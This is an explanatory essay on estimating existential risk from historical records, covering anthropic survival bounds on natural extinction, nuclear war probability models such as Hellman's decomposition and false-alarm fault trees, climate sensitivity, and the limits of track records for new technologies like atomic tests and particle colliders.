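If observers appear through a single step that occurs at a constant rate, the limit hardly changes. Even if that step would normally take billions of years, the likelihood only changes from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). The one-in-a-million limit rises from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about 0.8 per cent per century. The one-in-ten limit rises from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

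The shift is small because, when extinction risk is high, nearly all the species that become observers do so quickly. Suppose species like ours typically die out after 1,000 years and typically take a million years to become observers. When the few that succeed date their own fossils, nearly all will find a history of about 1,000 years, whereas humans find one of 200,000 years. The models with a rising rate or several steps work in much the same way, provided that early observers remain possible. With two steps, the species that succeed would typically find a history of about 2,000 years.

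A fixed waiting time removes that possibility. If observerhood always takes τ years, every observer's species has survived at least τ years whatever the extinction rate, so those years carry no information about that rate. The likelihood becomes e^(−μ(t−τ)). If τ were 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years would count, and the one-in-a-million limit would rise to 2.8 × 10⁻³ per year, or about 24 per cent per century. If τ were the full 200,000 years, there would be no limit. The rising-rate and several-step models approach the same result if their settings make early observers nearly impossible.

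Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed wait as implausible. At an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of surviving a 200,000-year wait is about one in 500 million. (They print one in 200 million, but e^(−20) is about one in 500 million.) They argue that someone who accepts that humanity survived against such odds has no good reason to rule out observers appearing early by equally improbable luck. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If the timing can vary by more than 100,000 years between human groups, the wait doesn't seem to be fixed.

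The argument from luck is the better of the two. Dating fossils takes far more knowledge than making art or stone blades, and science may need a long build-up even if art doesn't. But the argument defeats the limit only if the chance of early observers is extremely small. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues adjusted the several-step model until a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ would fit a 200,000-year record, they needed 16 steps, and the chance of observers within 10,000 years fell below one in a trillion.

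#### Is there a bias at all?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues against the claim that the shadow biases estimates from the historical record. Ćirković and colleagues' own mathematics shows how the bias could disappear. In their general model there are N periods, each with a chance α of disaster, and each disaster has a chance β of killing everyone. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is

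C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters in N periods. The last factor, which represents the luck of surviving, doesn't contain α. If we compare two possible values of α and hold β fixed, that factor cancels, and what remains is the formula we would have used if selection effects didn't exist. In terms of the 1,000 Earths, a dangerous world gives its survivors a misleading record, but it also has fewer survivors to be misled.

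This works only if we count our own existence as evidence. If we take it as given and consider only what survivors would observe, the bias returns. A species is more likely to survive in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so our survival seems to favour the safe world. The objection is that nobody could have observed the alternative. Philosophers still disagree, but the limit holds up fairly well either way. If our existence counts as evidence, we can use all 200,000 years, and even a fixed waiting time doesn't matter. If it doesn't count, the limit rises by less than a factor of two in the single-step model, and fails only if early observers were almost impossible.

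### Checks against fossils, craters and volcanoes

Extinction rates of other species provide an independent check, because whether those species died out has little to do with whether humans exist to study them. The highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Other estimates from fossils are several times lower. All are well below the limits from the 200,000-year record, though the highest is slightly above the one-in-ten limit for the whole genus. Humans may also be safer than a typical mammal, since we live in almost every habitat and can eat a wide range of foods.

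The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. This is a little shorter than for most mammals, but still consistent with the upper limit. Our own ancestors probably drove some hominin species to extinction, so the purely natural extinction rate would be even lower than these lifespans suggest.

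The hazards themselves are another check. If any one of them killed everyone more often than the limit allows, the limit would be wrong.

| Event | Average gap between events | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 0.02% |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 0.002% |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³ | 17,000 or 1.1 million years, depending on the study | 0.6% or 0.009% |
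| Flood basalt (lava flows on a continental scale) | 32 million years | 0.0003% |
| Dangerous nearby supernova | 100 million years | 0.0001% |
| Dangerous gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 0.00006% |
| Vacuum collapse | Over 1 billion years | Under 0.00001% |

These are the chances that the events will happen, and the chance of extinction is lower for any event that people could survive. An asteroid 1 km across might not even cause a global catastrophe. The long-run average also overstates this century's asteroid risk, because astronomers have found over 90 per cent of the large near-Earth objects and, as Baum reports, none of those is on course to hit us.

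Only the large eruptions are frequent enough to come close to the limit. One eruption every 17,000 years is an annual rate of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost as high as the most cautious limit and five times the one-in-ten limit. But at that rate, humans have survived about a dozen such eruptions in 200,000 years, so eruptions of this size can't usually cause human extinction.

The eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, the biggest of the past 2 million years, no longer suggests that humans survived by luck. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues called it perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, citing estimates that it cut the human population to about 1,000. Most evidence since then suggests that it did less harm. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population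 crash at the time. Baum cites climate modelling in which the parts of Africa where people lived cooled by less than 4°C, whereas an earlier model had the world cooling by 8 to 17°C. A short, severe catastrophe with a quick recovery is still possible.

Mass extinctions happen much less often than the limit would allow. There have been five major and 13 smaller ones in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

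### Natural hazards in a modern society

The limit applies to natural hazards that have not become more dangerous. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. One reason, according to Baum, who builds on Manheim's work, is that a disease that wiped out an isolated band of hunter-gatherers might have left no archaeological trace, while the same disease today could reach everyone. Humanity could have survived several encounters with a disease capable of killing almost everyone because there was nobody nearby to infect. Factory farms also give pathogens new opportunities to jump from animals to people.

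Baum's other examples include hazards that used to be harmless. Solar storms like the one that disrupted telegraph systems in 1859 occur about every 100 to 500 years, and for nearly all of human history they did essentially no damage. In 1967, a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning radar in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack. Baum also counts seven occasions between 1990 and 2018 when an object from space exploded in the atmosphere or hit the ground and some military reacted. Mani, Erwin and Johnson likewise write in *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that the risks from large eruptions and impacts have grown.

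Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse, and they calculate how much worse for a given claim about risk. Suppose someone claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction. The natural risk from all hazards together is below 1 in 14,000 per year on the most cautious limit and below 1 in 870,000 on the tightest one-in-ten limit. For the claim to be true, modern conditions must have multiplied the danger from disease by more than 14 on the first limit, or by more than 870 on the second. If a hazard's risk is more than twice the limit, most of it must come from modern conditions.

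A factor of 14 is large, but smaller increases could matter too. To reach 1 per cent per century, natural risk would have to rise by a factor of about 1.5 from the most cautious limit, about 9 from the one-in-ten limit for our species, and about 87 from the one for the genus. The most cautious limit requires the smallest increase because it allows for a natural risk much higher than the cross-checks suggest.

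Frequent pandemics don't imply a high risk of extinction. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (2023), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, puts the chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 per cent per year. For natural disease to cause extinction at a rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, one in every 20 to 30 such events would have to kill everyone. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, suggest that the frequency of extreme epidemics may triple over the next few decades. That would be seriously worse for public health, but the increase is in how often these epidemics happen compared with today, and it doesn't measure how much more likely each one has become to kill everyone since the Stone Age.

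A natural disease spread by air travel still counts as a natural risk, so natural risk can exceed the limit if human activity worsens it enough. A nuclear war that starts because someone mistakes an exploding asteroid for a missile is a joint catastrophe, with both natural and human causes, and a limit based on Stone Age evidence does not apply to it.

Baum accepts the survival argument for hazards that nobody could survive in any century, such as a nearby stellar explosion. His strongest objection is that the dominance claim also covers the permanent collapse of civilisation, and for most of the 200,000 years there was no civilisation to collapse. If we count only the 10,000 years or so in which there has been one, the one-in-ten limit is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per year, or about 2.3 per cent per century, and even that assumes that an ancient city was about as fragile as a modern electricity grid. A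 natural disaster would also have to cause a collapse from which survivors never recovered. Bostrom and Ord think that survivors would very probably recover, while Baum is less optimistic. We can't settle that disagreement from the survival record, because no advanced global civilisation has ever collapsed.

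## Estimating nuclear war and climate change from short records

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in an attack since August 1945. Those 81 years of evidence limit estimates of the risk of nuclear war much less tightly than 200,000 years of evidence limit estimates of the risk of natural extinction. Climate change has no comparable record. Analysts therefore also use near misses and models of how a war might start to estimate nuclear risk, and physics to estimate climate risk.

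### What 81 years without an attack can exclude

If an event has not happened in t years, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper limit on its annual rate at about 3/t. This is the survival formula used for natural risk, μ = ln(1/L) / t, with L set at 5 per cent, since ln(20) is about 3. For 81 years without a nuclear attack, the limit is 3.7 per cent per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in a century would be 1 − e^(−3.7), or about 97.5 per cent. The record is therefore compatible both with a rate of zero and with near-certain nuclear use within a century.

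Even the 3.7 per cent figure depends on a fairly weak standard of proof. Under the one-in-a-million standard used for the most cautious limit on natural extinction, an 81-year record would exclude only rates above 17 per cent per year.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a limit. It first assumes that every probability between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely, then updates on what has happened. After S events in T trials, the chance of an event in the next trial is (S + 1) / (T + 2). If each year is a trial, 81 years without a nuclear attack give a 1 in 83 chance, or 1.2 per cent, of an attack next year.

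But why should a trial be a year? Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want the chance of another ten quiet years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets two in three. The other uses ten one-year trials and gets 11 in 21, or about 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil remove the disagreement by dividing time ever more finely, which leads to

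P(no event in the next t years) = 1 / (1 + t/T)

If T is 81 and t is 100, the chance of no nuclear attack is 45 per cent, so the chance of at least one is 55 per cent.

Most of that 55 per cent comes from the starting assumption. If no meteorite had hit a particular house in 81 years, the formula would give the same 55 per cent chance of one hitting it in the next hundred. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when the record is short and we already have reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the original rule typically overestimates the probability of unprecedented events because it gives them a 50 per cent chance in the first period. We know from other evidence that meteorites rarely hit houses, but people disagree about what the other evidence on nuclear war shows.

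The two century figures, 97.5 and 55 per cent, differ partly because the first is an upper limit and the second an average, and partly because the first holds the rate fixed while Laplace's rule updates it as each year passes. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the second difference matters when converting an uncertain annual estimate into a century figure. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent per year. The average is 1 per cent, and a fixed rate of 1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance of war in a century. But the lower rate gives 9.5 per cent and the higher one 85 per cent, which average only 47 per cent. In the essay's own comparison, a fixed rate gives 76 per cent and a model that updates gives 57 per cent. Compounding a best guess for one year over a century will usually give too high a figure.

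Counting the attacks of 1945 as a nuclear war gives a historical rate of one in 81 years. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, reject this method because the probability changes with politics, and because the Second World War began before any country had nuclear weapons and ended when only one did, so nobody could retaliate with them. They add that the observation selection effect makes the past look safer than it was. That bias is small unless a nuclear war would have left almost nobody alive.

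### Hellman's four steps

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, tried to get more out of the history by decomposition. A full-scale nuclear war has never happened, but some of the steps towards one have. Engineers already used this kind of analysis for nuclear reactors, space systems and the disposal of chemical weapons. Hellman chose a single route to war, another crisis over Cuba, and multiplied four numbers:

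annual rate of war = λ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

- λ is the rate of events that could start such a crisis. He counted three in 50 years, or 6 per cent per year.
- P₁ is the chance that one of these events becomes a crisis. One of the three did, so he used 1/3.
- P₂ is the chance that a crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon. He used 10 to 50 per cent.
- P₃ is the chance that the use of one weapon leads to full-scale war. He again used 10 to 50 per cent.

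The product ranges from 0.02 to 0.5 per cent per year. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other way for a war to begin, but that holds only if the four inputs are right. His three events were the American missiles in Turkey that preceded the crisis of 1962, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba in the 1980s, and American plans for missile defence in Eastern Europe. Baum and colleagues point out that a slightly different history might have produced one event or five. There is no historical record for P₂ and P₃, so Hellman relied on the opinions of people who were there in 1962.

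#### Kennedy's odds

President Kennedy thought the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even", according to a 1965 book by his aide Theodore Sorensen. Writers often quote these odds but sometimes attribute them to others. The Harvard Gazette (2007), for example, attributes the same range to historians judging in hindsight, which makes Kennedy's impression sound like a research finding.

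Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how dangerous the crisis was. Hellman lists their views in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a Stanford University handout for a course he taught. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, feared that he would not live to see another Saturday night. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put the odds at about 1 per cent, and Douglas Dillon recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy and Dillon when he set P₂ at 10 to 50 per cent. If he had extended that range down to Bundy's 1 per cent, the bottom of his final range would have been ten times lower, at 0.002 per cent per year.

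He had good reason to discount them, because nobody in the room knew how dangerous the situation was. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel the invasion that several of Kennedy's advisers were urging. Historians are still unsure how freely the troops could have used these weapons. The Harvard Gazette reports that field commanders had authority to fire without asking Moscow, but a history based on Soviet archives found that the order giving that authority lacked one of its two signatures. Hellman thinks the Soviet commander could almost certainly have fired the weapons anyway.

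Kennedy was also estimating the chance of war rather than of a nuclear attack. Hellman concedes in a footnote that the remarks he relies on could refer to either a conventional or a full-scale nuclear war. He says the two possibilities roughly balance but doesn't show that they do.

The peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis is only weak evidence that Kennedy's alarm was misplaced, though a 2016 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, treats it as strong evidence. Peace had a 50 per cent chance if the risk of war was one in two, Kennedy's higher figure, and a 99 per cent chance if the risk was 1 per cent, Bundy's figure. The outcome was therefore about twice as likely on Bundy's figure. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should still give Kennedy's a probability of about one in three.

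### How close was each near miss?

The Cuban crisis is one of many incidents that might have led to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues list 60, including the Second World War, and sort the routes to nuclear war into 14 scenarios. They don't calculate a probability from the list because they would need to know how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that.

The estimated rate of nuclear war depends heavily on how likely the average incident was to cause one. The other 59 incidents happened over about 72 years, or 0.8 per year. If the average incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in nuclear war, the rate would be 0.08 per cent per year. If it had a 1 in 100 chance, the rate would be 0.8 per cent. A 1 in 10 chance would make it 8 per cent, but we can exclude that, since the chance of getting through 59 such incidents without a nuclear war would be about 1 in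 500. We can't use the historical record to choose between the two lower values, although they differ by a factor of ten.

Researchers interpret these incidents very differently. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that they ranged from not so close to very distant. In his view, the people in charge were nearly always careful. The historian Francis Gavin is also sceptical, and writes in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that the Cuban crisis was arguably the last real threat of a thermonuclear war.

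In 1962, American ships forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface by dropping depth charges. In one account, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo, and they would have launched it if a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, had not refused. In another, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, who never came close to launching it. The chance of a nuclear attack that day could have been tens of per cent or close to zero, depending on which witnesses are right.

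Some incidents would be ambiguous even if we knew more about them. When a computer fault sets off a false alarm and an officer catches it, the incident is evidence both that the first safeguard can fail and that the next one can work. To get a probability from it, we need to know how often the next safeguard would fail, and one success is weak evidence of that. The list of incidents is also incomplete because governments still keep some secret, according to Andrew Bennett, a political scientist who doesn't think case studies can produce precise estimates of past risk.

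Without an agreed measure of closeness to nuclear war, estimates of the risk can change greatly with the news. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, wrote that humanity had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and that since Russia's invasion of Ukraine it was doing so once a year. With one bullet in a six-chambered gun, the annual risk rises from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent. The war went on for at least three more years without a nuclear attack. At 17 per cent per year, there was a 58 per cent chance of three years without an attack, so the outcome is little evidence for or against his estimate.

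### A fault tree for false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, used one kind of near miss, the false alarm, more systematically. They modelled a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes such an alarm for a real attack and retaliates. Their fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause such a war, follows an alarm up the chain of command. In the American system, operators hold a first conference to investigate a signal from one type of sensor. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they have high confidence in the threat, the president joins a third conference and decides whether to launch.

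Between 1977 and 1983, American operators held between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year and either zero or two second-level ones. The only known third-level case on either side came in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket and Russia's leaders had to consider whether it was a missile from a submarine.

Barrett and colleagues drew each input from a range of plausible values and ran the model 10,000 times. The average result was a 2 per cent chance per year of an inadvertent war, the median was 0.9 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. If leaders never believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

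The steps that matter most have never happened, and for those the model uses Laplace's assumption that every probability is equally likely at the start. With only one known third-level alarm and no launch, that assumption would imply an average one-in-three chance that a leader would launch at the next one. For the other steps, the assumption oddly means that rarer false alarms raise the estimated chance that operators will escalate the next one, because the model has fewer examples of operators dismissing them. The alarm data are more than 40 years old, because the American warning command stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. Barrett and colleagues think that some inputs are probably too high, but also that the model omits many ways for the system to fail.

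They checked their result against history. No such war occurred in the 37 years from 1975, when the modelled systems were in place, to 2012, which gives an upper limit of 8 per cent per year. The model is consistent with this limit, but almost any model would be, as they more or less admit. They also note that Hellman separately estimated the rate of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent per year, close to their median. This is weaker support than it seems, because they took the frequency of crises from Hellman. The fault tree is more useful for comparing precautions. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall by about two-thirds.

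### From a nuclear war to extinction

None of these figures is a chance of extinction. To get one, we have to multiply the chance of war by the chance that the war kills everyone, and the evidence for the second number is of a different kind.

The blasts would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, mostly in and around the targeted cities. The main threat to everyone else would be famine caused by a nuclear winter. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues, who modelled the fires and the smoke, predicted that less soot would form and that it would spread less widely, so the cooling and the famine would be milder.

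The dispute concerns billions of deaths but has much less bearing on the risk of extinction. Even 5 billion deaths would leave around 3 billion people alive. Some of them would be in places such as New Zealand and south-eastern Australia, which are unlikely targets and where the sea would moderate the cold. Ord says in *The Precipice Revisited* that there is no known scientific pathway by which an all-out war with the arsenals of the time would cause human extinction, and no solid story about how it would permanently end civilisation.

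Ord's judgement depends on the size of the arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda counted about 12,500 in 2023, of which Russia had 5,889 and the United States 5,244. New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, could not be extended beyond February 2026. Two years before that date, Ord thought stockpiles would most likely grow as a result, "perhaps a long way". He concluded that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*, citing the treaty, the war in Ukraine and the withdrawal of the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. If arsenals grow a great deal, the chance that a war would cause extinction could rise even if the chance of war stays the same.

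### Estimating climate change from physics

The rule of three doesn't work for climate change. A nuclear war either starts in a given year or doesn't, but carbon dioxide accumulates, so a century without a climate catastrophe is no evidence that the next century will be safe. Ord instead estimates the risk by asking how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much damage the warming will do.

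Climate scientists used four standard emissions scenarios, the Representative Concentration Pathways. Many of the direst predictions come from the highest, RCP 8.5. By early 2024, Ord thought the world was clearly not on that path but heading for somewhere between the two lowest.

The answer to the second question depends on climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. If nothing else changed, doubling it would cause about 1.2°C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds change as well, so the real figure is higher and much harder to estimate. For about 40 years the likely range stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a figure above 4.5°C. In its sixth assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) narrowed the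 likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95 per cent chance of a figure below 5°C.

Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so

warming ≈ S × log₂(C / 280)

where S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is its level before the industrial revolution. At 560 parts per million, the warming is simply S. At 1,120, after two doublings, it is twice S: 3 to 9°C with the old range and 5 to 8°C with the new one. Extreme warming requires high emissions, high sensitivity or both, and Ord's estimate of the existential risk has fallen because both now look less likely. He adds that they fell for different reasons. People changed their emissions, whereas the climate was never as sensitive as scientists had feared it might be.

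The formula could fail at high concentrations, because it assumes that the climate keeps responding in the same way as it warms. Schneider and colleagues (2019) modelled low clouds over the oceans and found that the clouds might break up at around 1,300 parts per million, which would add 8°C of warming. They stressed that the result was very uncertain. Thawing permafrost could also add to the warming by releasing methane.

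#### The dispute over extreme outcomes

Physics helps much less with the third question. In *The Precipice*, Ord argued that even 20°C of warming, an unprecedented disaster, would leave many coastal areas habitable year-round. The only mechanism he knew of that could kill everyone was a runaway greenhouse effect, in which water vapor from evaporating oceans traps more and more heat, and current research suggests that this probably can't happen. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, also concluded in 2022 that the direct risk of extinction from climate change appears very low.

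In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues responded to this kind of reassurance by arguing that the worst outcomes, including extinction, are "dangerously unexplored". Kemp and Carla Cremer had already argued that climate change should be judged by how much it adds to the overall risk, and *Climate Endgame* makes a similar point about how climate change affects other threats.

The indirect effects of climate change could be as large as the direct ones. Suppose the stress of a warmer world raised the chance of full-scale nuclear war from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent per year. Over a century, that would raise the chance of war by about 6 percentage points. If one such war in a hundred led to extinction, climate change would have indirectly added 0.06 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Ord's conclusion about direct risk could be correct and still leave out this indirect risk.

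They also disagree about what to infer from the lack of a known pathway to extinction. If many researchers had looked for a pathway and found none, that would be good evidence that none exists. Kemp and colleagues say that few have looked. This lack of research is a good reason to be less confident in a very low estimate, but it isn't evidence for a high one.

### Ranges for each risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave both nuclear war and climate change about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and said that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. These estimates are his own judgements, not outputs of a model. The table's century figures for war assume a fixed annual rate, so their upper ends are probably too high.

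| Outcome | Source | Per year | Over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale nuclear war after a crisis over Cuba | Hellman | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Inadvertent nuclear war between the US and Russia | Barrett and colleagues | 0.02–7% | 2–99.9% |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | Ord | not given | 0.03–0.3% |
| Existential catastrophe from climate change | Ord | not given | 0.03–0.3% |

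Ord's central figure of 1 in 1,000 implies that about one full-scale war in 20 would be an existential catastrophe if the chance of such a war is at the bottom of Hellman's range, and about one in 390 if it is at the top.

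## Why past records say little about new technologies

Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack are compatible with a wide range of levels of risk. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have a far shorter track record. Waiting for a longer one would not solve the problem, because the technologies keep changing, researchers disagree about which past cases resemble them, and nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone.

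### Four ways a record can fail

A new technology has little or no exposure time, and the 95 per cent upper limit from the rule of three is almost useless for such a short record.

| Years without a catastrophe | Upper limit on the annual rate | Chance of a catastrophe within a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anything up to 100% |
| 1 | 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 81 | 0.037 | 3.6% |
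| 200,000 | 0.000015 | 0.0015% |

For an event that can happen only once, a rate of 3 per year means a 5 per cent chance (e^(−3)) of getting through the year without it. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, so there is no record with which to rule out any rate of catastrophe. For a technology with a five-year record, the absence of a catastrophe so far cannot rule out a 45 per cent chance of one next year. Anyone who thinks the danger is much smaller needs reasons other than the record. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1 per cent per century, would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

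Exposure also counts for less when the technology is becoming more powerful. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's 2014 brief, the first atomic bomb was a thousand times as destructive as earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times as destructive as the first atomic bomb. Suppose a technology's annual risk doubles every year. Five years of exposure are equivalent to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 1.94, years at the latest level of risk. Even a century would be equivalent to less than two years. If the technology became capable of causing a global catastrophe only last month, the earlier years don't count as exposure to that risk.

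There may also be no agreed reference class. Before the first atomic test in 1945, people could accurately have described it either as one more explosion, after countless others that had left the atmosphere intact, or as the first nuclear explosion, with no precedent. Only physics could show which description mattered. The possible reference classes for advanced AI differ even more. People could group it with earlier software, which has never come close to wiping out humanity, or with the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, which probably wiped out some of the other hominins.

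Finally, an existential catastrophe can leave nobody to record it or learn from it. After an air crash, investigators use the wreckage to correct their estimates and improve the next aircraft, but no investigators would survive a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth. A clean record of past experiments is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because people could only ever observe a record without such a catastrophe (an observation selection effect).

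### Doesn't the history of technology show that new ones are safe?

People have invented many technologies, and none has destroyed humanity. An argument from this fact treats each technology as a trial, so it doesn't need a long record for any single one. If each has a chance q of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance that N technologies are all safe is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N when N is large. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/(N + 2) for the next technology.

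The results depend almost entirely on what we count. The first two values of N below are only illustrations.

| Technologies counted | N | Upper limit on q | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major inventions | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Those that could kill many millions of people | 10 | 26% | 8% |
| Those that could kill most of humanity | 1 | 95% | 33% |
| Those that could kill everyone | 0 | None | 50% |

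Even the small risk in the first row adds up over many inventions. If people introduce another hundred major inventions this century and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance that at least one will is about 9.5 per cent.

But the first row includes printing presses and bicycles, which could never have killed everyone. Their record shows only that most technologies are harmless. The Future of Humanity Institute's brief calls the atomic bomb the first technology that could have destroyed most or all of the world's population, which makes N equal to 1. If Ord is right that there is no known way for today's nuclear arsenals to cause extinction, N may be zero for extinction.

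Some past technologies also have incomplete safety records, including nuclear weapons, which still exist and could still cause harm. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) gives the example of a radio message that astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico sent in 1974 towards stars 25,000 light years away. If contacting aliens is dangerous, a reply from those stars could not reveal this for almost 50,000 years.

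We can write q as s × d, where s is the share of technologies powerful enough to destroy humanity and d is the chance that such a technology does so. A thousand harmless inventions are evidence that s is small, so if someone claims that a new invention could end the world, we should start out doubtful and ask how. But they are almost no evidence about d, so they don't help us estimate the risk from a technology once there is good evidence that it has the necessary power.

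A fairer reference class might be technologies that competent scientists feared in advance. Physics has two well-documented cases, the first atomic test and the particle colliders, and in both the feared catastrophe didn't happen.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Physicists at Los Alamos feared that the first atomic test, called Trinity, might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans without stopping. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller analyzed the danger and found it unreasonable to expect that fusing nitrogen nuclei would keep the reaction going, and an unlimited reaction even less likely. They also considered hydrogen in clouds of steam from the oceans and judged it less dangerous. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes their argument as convincing and based on well-established physics.

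They did not estimate a probability, but they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. In their last line, which Baum quotes, they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

A probability appeared later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. She also reported that calculations had put it slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would give such a figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large.

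Baum counts 2,057 nuclear detonations, including the two attacks on Japan, and none has ignited the atmosphere. Treated purely as trials, they would set an upper limit of about 0.15 per cent on the chance of ignition per detonation, which is 500 times Compton's figure. Physicists are much more confident that ignition won't happen than this record alone would justify, because they understand why the reaction can't spread. Before the first detonation in 1945, they had only theory to rely on.

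### The particle colliders

Particle colliders smash together beams of particles travelling at close to the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, both caused public alarm. Critics worried that a collision might trigger a vacuum collapse, create a black hole or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary matter. A dangerous strangelet would attract atomic nuclei and convert them into the same kind of matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

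Kent lists five things that would all have to be true for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to be possible, and RHIC would have to be able to make them. A strangelet would then have to survive being slowed by surrounding matter, and fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against the first three convincing. The physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, quoted in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), called it "exceedingly unlikely" that RHIC could make even tiny strangelets. But they wrote that repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough when the whole Earth was at stake.

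#### The cosmic-ray argument

Natural events can substitute for the missing record. Hut and Rees's argument about vacuum collapse also applies to strangelets. The Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic ray collisions, so similar collisions in particle accelerators can't be very dangerous.

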